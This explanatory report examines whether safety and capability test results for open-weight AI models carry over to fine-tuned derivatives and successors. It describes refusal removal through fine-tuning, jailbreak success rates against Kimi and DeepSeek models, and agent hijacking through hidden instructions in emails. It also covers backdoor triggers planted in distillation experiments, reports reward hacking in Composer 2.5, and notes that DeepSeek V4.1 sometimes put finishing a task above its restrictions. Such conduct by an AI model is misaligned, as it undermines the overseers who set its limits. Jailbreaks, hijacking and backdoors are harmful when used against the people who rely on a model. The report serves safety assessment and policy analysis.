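A released model's test score can be misleading. The released gpt-oss scored about 0% on a biology test that requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it beat the human expert baseline of about 20%, partly because the refusals were removed and partly because its performance improved. The trained model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

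| Biology test | Specially trained gpt-oss compared with earlier open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published protocols | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers on biological threats | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Significantly better than all three |
| Four tests by SecureBio, a non-profit | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser |

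The trained model scored one point higher than o3 on the test of unwritten knowledge and lower on the other three internal tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level of biological risk, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already available to the public. They wrote that the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

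Earlier open-weight releases served as the baseline for a later one. OpenAI tested the DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba models too late to affect those models, but the results informed a decision about gpt-oss that had not yet been made. The baseline also changed during the work. SecureBio could not include Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking because both came out after it had finished its analysis.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they gave the rival open-weight models no equivalent training, and so underestimated what an attacker could do with those models. For OpenAI's purpose, this error was on the cautious side, because equal training would probably have raised the rivals' scores and made gpt-oss look less dangerous by comparison. The study therefore gives only another lower bound on how dangerous DeepSeek R1-0528 or Kimi K2 could become.

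In hacking, by contrast, gpt-oss improved only slightly after the team trained it on 264 challenges. Its gain on a separate professional-level set was within the margin of error, and its score stayed below o3's. Other techniques added no more than four percentage points. On five cyber ranges, every model scored 0% unless the testers gave hints. The team estimated that gpt-oss would need about 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be acceptable to someone searching public code for flaws, but would probably alert the defenders of a live system.

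In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from better use of the browser. Neither could help much with hacking, because the original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tests and the browser produced useful information only 4% of the time. The model mostly failed at general skills, such as managing its time and sticking with a promising approach, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively in those. The gap between the floor and the ceiling was therefore small for hacking but large for at least some of the biology.

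This ceiling depended on what the team tried. Wallace and colleagues list small training sets and simple tools among the study's limits, and they did not try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Training methods also improve, so a worst-case study can go out of date as people apply newer methods to weights they have already downloaded.

### What Anysphere built on Kimi K2.5

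Anysphere, the American company that makes the programming tool Cursor, is a real example of the well-funded outsider that Wallace and colleagues had to imagine, though its aim was a better coding assistant. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, and by March Anysphere was selling Composer 2, a model it had built from K2.5's weights. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Anysphere first trained K2.5 further on a large collection of text, most of it code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. When Anysphere tried its recipe on a smaller Qwen model, it found that gains from the extra code training carried through to the reinforcement learning stage.

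Lee Robinson, a vice president at Anysphere, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 came from the base model, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). Anysphere therefore used roughly three times as much computing on the model as Moonshot had. Composer 2.5 followed on 18 May and started from the same K2.5 weights. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that 85% of the computing behind Composer 2.5 went into Anysphere's own training, which is nearly six times Moonshot's share if Anysphere counted the same way both times.

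The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that Composer 2 scored 61.3 on CursorBench, Anysphere's internal benchmark, compared with 44.2 for its predecessor, Composer 1.5, and 58.2 for Claude Opus 4.6. Composer 2.5 matched GPT-5.5 on CursorBench and on a public coding benchmark less than four weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Anysphere designed CursorBench and published the comparison itself, so an independent test might be less favourable.

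Even so, a test of K2.5 in January would have given little idea of what could be built on the same weights by May. Someone who estimated the gap only from released open-weight models would have missed the improvement too. Anysphere sells Composer as a service, so an attacker cannot download the improved version. But a government with a similar budget could probably use the same method to improve a model's hacking ability.

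The case also shows how easily people can lose track of where a model came from. Anysphere did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2, and confirmed the connection only after a developer called Fynn found an internal model name beginning "kimi-k2p5" in data returned by the service. Aman Sanger, one of the company's founders, called the omission "a miss", according to Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy*. Moonshot said the use was authorised. Before that confirmation, a researcher who had found a flaw in K2.5 would have had no reason to warn Composer's customers.

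SpaceX bought Anysphere in August 2026. In November, *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the company had told two congressional committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models. The company cited geopolitical risk as the reason, not a test result.

### How long refusals survive

Further training can remove a model's refusals much more easily than its abilities. Wallace and colleagues reduced gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero with a modest amount of further training, and the model kept its score on the GPQA science questions. The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai reports that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training, and that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can have the same effect. A hospital that adapts a model to its style of notes could therefore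 make it less cautious without intending to.

Some researchers have tried to build longer-lasting protection by training a finished model so that it can no longer use dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested two of the strongest techniques for doing this. Further training on ordinary encyclopaedia text unrelated to biological threats quickly undid the protection. Earlier studies had consistently undone similar techniques within several hundred training steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a small batch of examples.

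A test in which a released model refuses every harmful request therefore doesn't show that its derivatives will refuse any. If the released model readily complies, most derivatives probably will too, unless someone adds new safeguards.

Refusals may also hide more dangerous ability in larger models. The framework cites evidence that the gap in dangerous ability between a model with safeguards and the same model without them grows with size. Two models with identical refusal scores could therefore have modified versions that differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

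A more useful test would measure the training steps, data or money needed to remove the protection. This is hard to do well. According to the framework, common methods of testing durability can make safeguards look stronger than they are, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists evaluation under realistic tampering as an unsolved problem.

### Leaving dangerous text out of the training data

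If a model never learned something, removing its refusals won't supply the knowledge, so someone has to teach it. O'Brien and colleagues, who work mainly at the non-profit EleutherAI and at UK AISI, tested how much protection this gives. They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, and used a list of key terms to flag documents that might concern biological threats. The stricter version of the filter dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set, while a milder version used a small classifier to keep some of them during the last phase of training.

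The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge. On biology questions that serve as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they scored no better than chance in the format that was hardest to answer by guessing. The format mattered because always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test.

They then trained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subjects, which took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. The models still resisted learning the material, and did so for more than ten times as long as models whose protection was added after training. Further training on encyclopaedia text had no effect on them.

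O'Brien and colleagues do not claim that this is enough. Anyone able to run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost, and 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the text the models originally trained on. An organisation that spent like Anysphere would train on far more. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would have more trouble finding good data than running more training. The harmless stand-in dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and real instructions for weapons would be harder to collect.

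Filtering also fails if the user supplies the missing information. A filtered model answered well when given a passage containing the answer, so a search tool could make up for some of what such a model never learned. Adding one of the other protective techniques prevented this, but no combination of defences held when the model was both trained further and given the relevant text.

The study used small models, with less than a hundredth as many weights as GLM-5.2. It also tested knowledge of facts, which depends on a limited number of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works less well against general tendencies such as producing abusive text, and other researchers' experiments support this. Hacking may also be difficult to filter out because it draws on ordinary programming, which developers want their models to learn. Moonshot left cyber-related data out of Kimi K3.1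 Pro's training, which tests this on a much larger model.

Partly filtering a model's training data may achieve little. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out hazardous text and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model trained on the full datasets, and found no clear difference in biology.

#### A disagreement over how long filtering lasts

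Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, applied the same idea to suppressing medical knowledge. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text and trained models of 113 million to about 1 billion weights on the rest. They then measured how many tokens of medical papers a filtered model had to be trained on to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one.

For the largest model, filtering alone lasted only 0.10 million tokens. Applying an unlearning technique after training raised this to 0.15 million, and filtering individual words instead of whole documents gave 0.23 million. The paper's own method uses some of the removed documents during the original training, periodically adjusting the model to predict them worse. It lasted 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as filtering alone. In the smallest model the advantage was only threefold, so the method seems to work better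 as models grow. The model lost some ability in biology, the subject closest to medicine, but little elsewhere.

The 0.10 million tokens in this study and the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance* are not directly comparable because the two teams measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens until a model predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model, while O'Brien and colleagues measured how well models answered questions. Predicting the next word of a medical paper may depend partly on its style and vocabulary, which a model can pick up quickly. In Glarou and Jaggi's longer experiments, models trained with their method were still worse at medical questions than models with filtering alone, even after they had caught up on predicting text. The two studies also used different models, subjects and filters.

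The disagreement matters for *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which argues that a developer could teach a filtered model the missing material for legitimate users with little retraining, while an adversary would need much more. On Glarou and Jaggi's measure, the first stage of relearning took little retraining for everyone. A tester who reports that a filtered model lacks some dangerous knowledge should therefore also report how much retraining the model withstood and how they measured it.

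### Backdoors, biases and other inherited traits

Fine-tuning usually changes only a small part of the information in a model's weights. *Inherited Weights* (2026) argues that a derivative therefore keeps most of what the original acquired in its main training, including its cultural assumptions and distribution of opinions. It may also keep backdoors and private text that the original had memorised. Someone who measures political bias in a Qwen model therefore probably learns something about its lightly modified derivatives, but less about one with as much further training as Composer 2.5.

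If a developer trained a model to refuse certain political subjects, later training can probably remove those refusals like any others. Perplexity, an AI search company, published a retrained version of DeepSeek-R1 that it described as uncensored. If the developer instead slanted the relevant text in the main training data or left it out, a modified version would probably inherit the slant, and its maker might not notice. This is an inference from how models learn, and the evidence on censorship in modified versions is much weaker than on refusals in general.

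Distillation can pass on traits by a different route, because the new model (the student) does not have to start from the weights of the older one (the teacher). Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, planted a simple backdoor in teachers from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, which made them refuse ordinary requests that contained a rare pair of letters. They then trained a smaller student from the same family as each teacher on 3,000 requests, 150 of which contained the trigger. They also tested six wrong triggers to see whether each model responded only to the exact letters or to anything odd.

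| Family and position of the trigger | Teacher refused: right trigger / wrong triggers | Student refused: right trigger / wrong triggers | What happened to the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random position | 96% / 51% | 16% / 19% | It disappeared |
| Gemma, random position | 100% / 14% | 79% / 26% | It survived and became less precise |
| Llama, end of the request | 100% / 71% | 97% / 6% | It survived and became more precise |

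The Gemma teachers responded to the trigger anywhere in a request, but their students responded only when it came at the end. Knowing the teacher's backdoor was therefore not enough to predict the student's, and an auditor who put the trigger letters anywhere else in the request would have missed the student's backdoor.

Clean Llama and Gemma students trained without a teacher, on data that included the 150 planted examples, learned the version of the backdoor with the trigger at the end almost as well as students that had a teacher. So even if CAISI finds no backdoor in a published model, someone who fine-tunes it on contaminated data can still introduce one. Sumit and colleagues recommend testing teacher and student on the same inputs, with the trigger in several positions, and comparing them with a student that had no teacher.

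Their models were small, with at most four billion weights, and the backdoor was crude. The students' training data also contained the trigger. Earlier work had found that such simple triggers do not pass to a student whose training data lacks them, although attackers can design more complicated ones that do.

A model can learn some traits from training data that shows no visible sign of them. Sumit and colleagues cite *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and others, 2025), which found that a student model can pick up a trait from a teacher's unrelated outputs if the two share the same base model. For example, a model with a hidden preference for one company might pass it on through text that never mentions the company. *Distill to Detect* (2026) uses a related method to plant biases through training text that looks unbiased, so checking only the text won't reveal them. It proposes exaggerating a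 suspected bias until an ordinary test can detect it, but warns that this may work less well for backdoors or for biases written directly into the weights.

Hidden traits can pass from one model to another through training on its output only if the two share a base model. For example, two people who fine-tune the same Qwen model could pass traits between their versions if one trains on the other's output. This may be fairly common because Qwen has so many derivatives, though the 66 models in Qwen3 alone do not all share a starting point. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude's answers, as the US government alleges, Claude's hidden traits should not have carried over, because the two models have different origins. Kimi could still have learned anything openly present in the answers.

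Later training can also create traits that the original model lacked. Anysphere warned that Composer 2.5 was more prone to reward hacking, which means earning credit for a task without doing it properly. According to The Indian Express, the company blamed its own artificial training tasks, so testing the original model, Kimi K2.5, could not have revealed the problem.

| Finding about the released model | Does it carry over to derivatives? | Strength of the evidence |
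|---|---|---|
| It can do a dangerous task | Yes, as a floor on what people can get from the weights, although a particular derivative may be worse | Strong, since anyone can go back to the original files |
| It gets a certain score in its standard form | Mostly, for moderately compressed copies | Limited: CAISI reproduced two benchmark results with an eight-bit GLM-5.2 |
| It cannot do a dangerous task | Not reliably, because further training or better tools may supply the ability | Strong that this can happen, but the size of the gain varies: large for gpt-oss in some biology, small in hacking |
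| It refuses harmful requests | No | Strong, from several independent studies |
| It complies with harmful requests | Usually, unless someone adds safeguards | Moderate, mostly inference |
| It lacks knowledge that its developer filtered out | For a while, but retraining or supplied text can make up for it | Moderate for small models and biology; the measured durability differs widely between studies |
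| It has a backdoor | Sometimes, and the trigger may work differently | Moderate for distilled models, from small models and one simple trigger |
| It has no backdoor | No, because contaminated training data can add one | Moderate, from the same experiments |
| It has certain opinions or cultural assumptions | Probably, after light fine-tuning | Moderate, with little evidence on heavily retrained models |
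| It censors political subjects | Unclear; probably easier to remove if it comes from trained refusals | Weak |

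## Whether a successor repeats its predecessor's safeguard results

Findings about a model's safeguards are harder to project onto its successor than findings about its ability, because the people who build the successor may have read the earlier test results. Ability tends to rise whatever outsiders publish, since every developer wants its next model to be better at programming and reasoning. Developers differ much more in how hard they work to prevent misuse, and any of them can change policy between releases. A model's refusals also come mostly from the last stages of training, which a company can redo for far less money than it takes to train a new model from scratch.

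FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, measured how much developers differ by estimating what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. The attacker would do this by jailbreaking them, which means getting past their safety rules with specially written input. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) reported that the costs differed more than a hundredfold under identical conditions. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, but it jailbroke both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All four are closed models from large American companies, so the difference probably comes mainly from how much each company invested in safeguards.

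### How a warning changes what it predicts

Let *h* be the chance that a developer tries to fix a weakness before its next release. Let *p* be the chance that the weakness survives if the developer doesn't try, and *q* the chance that it survives if the developer does. The successor then has the weakness with probability:

P(weakness in successor) = (1 − h) · p + h · q

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that *p* is 90% and *q* is 30%. If there is a 10% chance that the developer will try, the forecast is 84%. If publicity raises that chance to 60%, the forecast falls to 54%, although nobody has learned anything new about the model. Publishing a prediction that the next release will probably fail can therefore make the prediction less accurate.

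This also makes the forecast hard to score afterwards. If the successor passes, the tester may have misjudged the original model, or the developer may have acted on the warning. In the second case, the warning succeeded even though the forecast was wrong. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing what the developer did between the two releases.

A successor's pass is also weaker evidence of safety when it follows a public warning, because the developer may have trained the successor to refuse the requests in the published report while similar requests still work.

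### The tests of Kimi K3 and K2.6

For example, several outside groups tested Moonshot's Kimi models in the months before the company changed its training. When UK AISI and CAISI measured Kimi K3's hacking ability in July 2026, they also recorded whether it would cooperate. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or from attacking the simulated company network. The two institutes tested only hacking, so their result can't be extended to biological or chemical weapons.

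The security company Mindgard tested Kimi K2.6 and a version called K3 Swarm in the same month. It jailbroke both, and the models then discussed biological weapons and assassinations and offered further ideas unprompted. Mindgard also thought hackers could use a jailbroken K2.6 to run code on connected computers and reach the internet. Mint notes that Mindgard did not establish whether the advice on weapons or assassinations would work.

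Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July, the date by which Moonshot had promised to release K3's weights, and wrote again about a week later. K2.6 was already public, so the email could realistically improve only later models. Mindgard published its findings on 12 September but left out the essential details of its method. According to Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii au convins un IA chinez să le explice cum se fabrică*, a Romanian report on the BBC's story, Mindgard says Moonshot got in touch only after the BBC asked Moonshot for comment.

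Moonshot told the BBC that it was reviewing the matter and welcomed outside testing. In an email to Mindgard, it said that its model generally refused such requests at a high rate in internal evaluations. This is consistent with Mindgard's findings, since a model can refuse nearly all plain requests and still comply when someone uses a jailbreak.

### What Moonshot changed in K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with substantially more post-training, the further training that follows a model's main training on text. Moonshot had noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training increased. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the company attributed this skill to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in its reinforcement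 learning.

Moonshot removed the security material from both and kept the general programming tasks. It then tested the model on an internal benchmark built from recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and has three attempts to take control of it. K3.1 Pro solved 81.0% of the tasks, while a similar version trained with the security material left in solved 90.5%.

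Colville reports that K3 had scored 33 on this benchmark. The removal therefore cut the gain from the new post-training by about a sixth. Moonshot concluded that better general programming data had also improved the model's hacking ability.

The benchmark is probably very small. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (a Chinese technology site's report on the release) reproduces Moonshot's scores for two other open-weight models, 85.7% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 57.1% for GLM-5.3. All five scores match solving 19, 18, 17, 12 and 7 tasks out of 21. If the benchmark does have 21 tasks, removing the data lowered K3.1 Pro's score by two tasks, and luck could easily produce that difference. The rise from 7 tasks to 17 between K3 and K3.1 Pro is much harder to attribute to luck.

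Outsiders still cannot check the effect of the removal, because Moonshot has not published the version that scored 90.5%. They can test K3.1 Pro itself, whose weights were on Hugging Face by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

Moonshot said it did not want to push the frontier of hacking ability forward. It said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that ability should spread gradually. It also argued that open models help defenders, such as people checking old code that rarely gets a security review. By Moonshot's own figures, K3.1 Pro scored 74.7 on the public ExploitBench test, while three leading closed models scored between 83 and 100. Maier points out that the company's case depends largely on an internal benchmark.

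DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's benchmark, probably by one task. The version Moonshot held back would have beaten both. Holding it back may therefore have lowered the best hacking ability available in open weights, but only slightly, because a rival had already published a model at about the same level.

### The tests of K3.1 Pro

Within days of the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, FAR.AI tested whether the model would help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026), Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine report that it complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests. After they bypassed its safeguards, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests, and the bypass worked in every field they tested.

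Most misuse requires more than a compliant answer. A model may give wrong instructions for making a weapon, and a person may lack the materials or skill to follow correct ones. The 99.4% measures how often the safeguards failed, and it is the highest figure from FAR.AI's tests, not an average.

According to Colville, K3.1 Pro scored higher than any other open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's cyber benchmarks and, unlike some other Chinese models, did not refuse any questions on safety grounds. This can be consistent with the 0.3% compliance rate because FAR.AI's direct requests were openly harmful, whereas cyber benchmarks usually present an exercise, such as finding the flaw in a given program. A model can refuse to help with an attack but still carry out every step of one when the request looks like ordinary security work.

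| Finding about K2.6 or K3 | Later finding about K3.1 Pro | Did it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| K3's safeguards did not prevent hacking tasks (UK AISI and CAISI) | It refused no questions in Artificial Analysis's cyber tests | Yes, on a different test |
| Mindgard jailbroke K2.6 and K3 Swarm on dangerous subjects | FAR.AI bypassed its safeguards in every field it tested | Yes, with different testers and requests |
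| Moonshot's models refuse most dangerous requests (the company's own evaluations) | It complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests | Yes |
| K3 gained full control on none of the 41 ExploitBench tasks | It solved 81.0% of the exploit tasks in Moonshot's internal test | No, if Moonshot's figures are right |

The earlier findings about safeguards were a good guide to the new model, but the finding about ability was out of date within about three months. A reader of the July report could have expected K3.1 Pro to cooperate with hacking tasks, but not to be so much better at them. The combination of cooperation and ability matters more than either alone, because a model that cooperates but cannot finish an attack is much less useful to a criminal than one that cooperates and usually succeeds.

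The K3 tests also did not indicate that Moonshot would remove hacking material from its training data. That was a change in company policy, and testing a released model cannot reveal a decision its developer has not yet made.

### Whether the tests caused the change

No available source shows that outside testing led Moonshot to remove the data. The timing is consistent with that, because the institutes reported on K3's hacking ability three months before the K3.1 Pro announcement. But Moonshot's explanation, as Maier gives it, begins with the company's own measurements during training, and neither Maier nor Colville connects the removal to the institutes or Mindgard.

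The change also doesn't match the weaknesses testers had reported. The institutes found that K3's safeguards let it attempt attacks, and K3.1 Pro still appears willing to attempt them. Mindgard's jailbreaks concerned biological weapons and assassinations, while Moonshot removed material about hacking. A company responding to either finding would probably have worked on refusals first.

Moonshot may have had other reasons, possibly several at once. A September report by Z.ai and Concordia AI had suggested filtering training data to make open-weight models safer. In the week before the announcement, the Chinese government proposed its export controls on AI tools for hacking, The Indian Express reports. The proposal probably came too late to affect the training, though Moonshot may have known earlier what officials were considering.

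Removing the material was still a sensible choice for an open-weight developer. People can quickly strip refusals from published weights, whereas missing knowledge has taken longer to restore in some experiments, at least in small models and in biology. FAR.AI's result suggests that the refusals Moonshot relied on for everything else gave little protection against a determined user.

### DeepSeek's record

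Testers have followed DeepSeek's models for longer than Kimi's. In February 2025, FAR.AI called DeepSeek-R1's guardrails "illusory and easily removed", according to its *Red-Teaming & Evaluation* page. It said the same of several closed models that customers could fine-tune, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, so DeepSeek was not unusual at the time.

In CAISI's September 2025 evaluation, R1-0528 was the most secure DeepSeek model tested, but it complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak. The American models tested for comparison complied with 8%.

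CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, to divert it from its user's task. On average, agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as agents running on the American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and gave away login details.

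FAR.AI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, a few weeks after its release. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report in *Security Stress Test* that the model refused every direct harmful request but that three kinds of attack succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. The attacks took 15 minutes to two and a half hours of effort and required no expertise in machine learning. Some jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, but V4 Pro kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and programming while jailbroken.

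| Date | Tester | DeepSeek model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | FAR.AI | R1 | Testers easily removed its guardrails |
| September 2025 | CAISI | R1-0528 | 94% compliance with a common jailbreak; 12 times as likely to be hijacked as American models |
| May 2026 | FAR.AI | V4 Pro | No compliance with direct requests; 98–100% after a jailbreak |
| Autumn 2026 | Fangcun AI | V4.1 | Substantially safer than earlier DeepSeek models, with some problems remaining |

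CAISI's 2025 finding on misuse predicted the result for V4 Pro well. CAISI and FAR.AI used different requests and jailbreaks, so the rise from 94% to nearly 100% doesn't mean that DeepSeek's safeguards got worse. Struppek and colleagues did not test hijacking, so their results don't show whether it became easier or harder.

The quickest of FAR.AI's three attacks gives the clearest evidence that a weakness carried over from one release to the next. Someone had written a jailbreak for DeepSeek-V3.2 and posted it on social media. FAR.AI used it unchanged on V4 Pro, and it worked every time. DeepSeek could have collected the jailbreak and trained against it before releasing V4 Pro. FAR.AI concluded that any updates to the safeguards had failed to address it, but could not tell whether DeepSeek had tried.

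Companies may be quicker to fix hijacking than misuse. A hijacked agent harms the paying customer, so the developer loses business if the weakness persists. Someone who jailbreaks a model to plan an attack usually harms other people, and the developer may lose little business. If so, misuse findings should carry over to successors more reliably than hijacking findings, but nobody appears to have run the same hijacking test on enough successive models to show it.

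DeepSeek's safeguards may have improved since May. Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety company, found version 4.1 substantially safer than earlier DeepSeek models and close to the leading closed models in several areas, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*. It also found that the model sometimes prioritized finishing a task over the restrictions it had been given. Global Times is a state-run newspaper, and the article gives no scores, doesn't connect the improvement to earlier outside tests, and doesn't show whether the old V3.2 jailbreak still works on version 4.1.

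### Developers who acted on a finding

The evidence that outside tests influenced models is stronger for closed models. FAR.AI published a test of whether models would try to persuade people of harmful things, and it worked with OpenAI to test GPT-5. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* says this work led OpenAI and Google to make fixes that improved GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. FAR.AI also found that GPT-5 had stronger safeguards than OpenAI's earlier o3 against requests about chemical and biological weapons. The claim of influence comes from FAR.AI, which benefits from being seen as effective, but it is more direct than anything in the Kimi record.

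Projecting o3's results onto GPT-5 would have been too pessimistic, partly because of the testing itself. OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that withstood FAR.AI's attacks in July 2026, so the improvement seems to have lasted.

Google's record is more mixed. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a later model than the one Google had fixed, was one of the two whose safeguards failed in the July comparison. That comparison covered weapons and cyberattacks, while the earlier test covered persuasion, so Google may have kept its fix without strengthening its other safeguards.

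Both companies could also repair a model that people were already using. Google improved Gemini 2.5 Pro without waiting for a new generation. Moonshot and DeepSeek can make such repairs only on their own services.

### What makes a safeguard finding informative

Findings about one model best predict the next when the developer trains both in similar ways. K3.1 Pro shares K3's main training, so it probably retains anything dangerous K3 learned there, even though Moonshot removed hacking material from the later stages. Its refusals are harder to predict from K3, because developers usually teach refusals in post-training and Moonshot greatly increased post-training for K3.1 Pro. The extra training doesn't seem to have made the refusals robust. More training doesn't fix a jailbreak unless it includes training against jailbreaks.

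For a successor to repeat its predecessor's results, the developer's policy also has to stay the same. Moonshot now has a stated policy on hacking ability, and later Kimi models will probably follow it unless the company announces a change or competition pushes it to abandon the policy. Colville reports that a DeepSeek researcher said at a conference in November that the lab was exploring whether to restrict some of its models' capabilities. If it does, V4 Pro's failures will be a less reliable guide to DeepSeek's next model.

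Testers need to repeat the same test on the successor. FAR.AI's reuse of the V3.2 jailbreak shows more about how DeepSeek treats known weaknesses than its two new attacks do, because a new attack may succeed even against a developer that fixed everything it knew about. Moonshot has published a score for Kimi K3.1 Pro on ExploitBench, one of the institutes' two hacking tests, but that score measures the model's ability, not its safeguards. No outside group appears to have repeated the institutes' check of K3's safeguards, or Mindgard's jailbreaks, on K3.1 Pro. Repeating them would show whether Moonshot had dealt with the specific weaknesses that outsiders reported.

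If testers reuse the same test, a developer can train its next model to pass it. They can guard against this by running the old requests alongside new ones the developer has never seen. If the successor refuses the old requests but answers the new ones, the developer has probably fixed the published examples but not the underlying weakness.

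## What governments, defenders and developers have done with the findings

A test of Kimi K3 could have influenced Moonshot's decision to publish the weights only if the result came out first, and UK AISI had not planned for that. In its July study of the gap, it said it would test K3 once the weights were public, which Moonshot had announced for the end of the month. Its joint assessment with CAISI appeared sooner, on 23 July, a week after the hosted launch. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, as promised, according to *China’s Moonshot releases breakthrough AI model for free download* (2026), a report by the Emirati state news agency WAM.

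Anyone who wanted Moonshot to delay the release had four days to ask. Neither WAM nor Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* mentions such a request, and UK AISI and CAISI made none in their assessment. Officials had little reason to ask, since the institutes' main finding was that K3 performed "significantly below" the best American models at hacking. The institutes also noted that four closed models already available to the public had completed the same simulated attack. But those models normally run with safeguards, which the institutes had switched off for the test, and K3's own safeguards did not prevent any of its attacks.

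The institutes updated their page on 12 August, two weeks after the weights came out. The updated version is still based on the few tests that Moonshot's hosting had allowed.

The US government can act much faster when a model runs on an American company's servers. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). After 27 July, nobody could switch K3 off for all its users.

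Several other decisions about open-weight models fell in the same three weeks.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Moonshot launched the hosted version of K3 |
| 22 July | The White House science adviser accused Moonshot of covert distillation and of using chips it was not authorised to have |
| 23 July | UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of K3 |
| 24 July | Technology companies published a letter defending open weights; the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products |
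| 27 July | Moonshot published K3's weights |
| 31 July | Two House committees announced that they had extended their investigation of Chinese open-weight models to DoorDash |
| 4 August | The White House told AI companies that its new testing programme would not cover open-weight models |

The public explanations for these decisions concern theft, data security and the needs of American industry. K3's hacking scores do not feature in them.

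### How long the results took

In *Red Lines*, published on 12 June 2026, the think tank CNAS complained that the Commerce Department had released only three assessments of Chinese models, each weeks or months after the model's release and after the technical analysis was complete. CNAS wanted the department to publish its assessments within 72 hours of a model's release.

| Model | Available to the public | Date of CAISI's results | Delay |
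|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | 30 September 2025 | Four months |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | At least a month |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | December 2025 | Between three and eight weeks |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April 2026 | About 1 May 2026 | One week |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 (weights) | 8 July 2026 | 22 days |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 (hosted) | 23 July 2026 | One week, and four days before the weights |

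CNAS's complaint fits the 2025 results better than the V4 Pro evaluation, which took a week. CAISI also had a week for K3, but it could run far fewer tests without the weights, so access to the weights seems to matter at least as much as the deadline.

A three-day deadline would force testers to drop more tests. A typical run of GPT-6 Astra on AISI's hardened cyber range took 42.6 hours, so even with many attempts running in parallel, testers would have little time to set up, check for mistakes or repeat a failed run. The deadline would mostly help hosting companies and their customers, who may adopt a model within days. Testers could give them a quick check of safeguards and hijacking first, then run the fuller ability tests.

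### Defenders and the time it takes to patch

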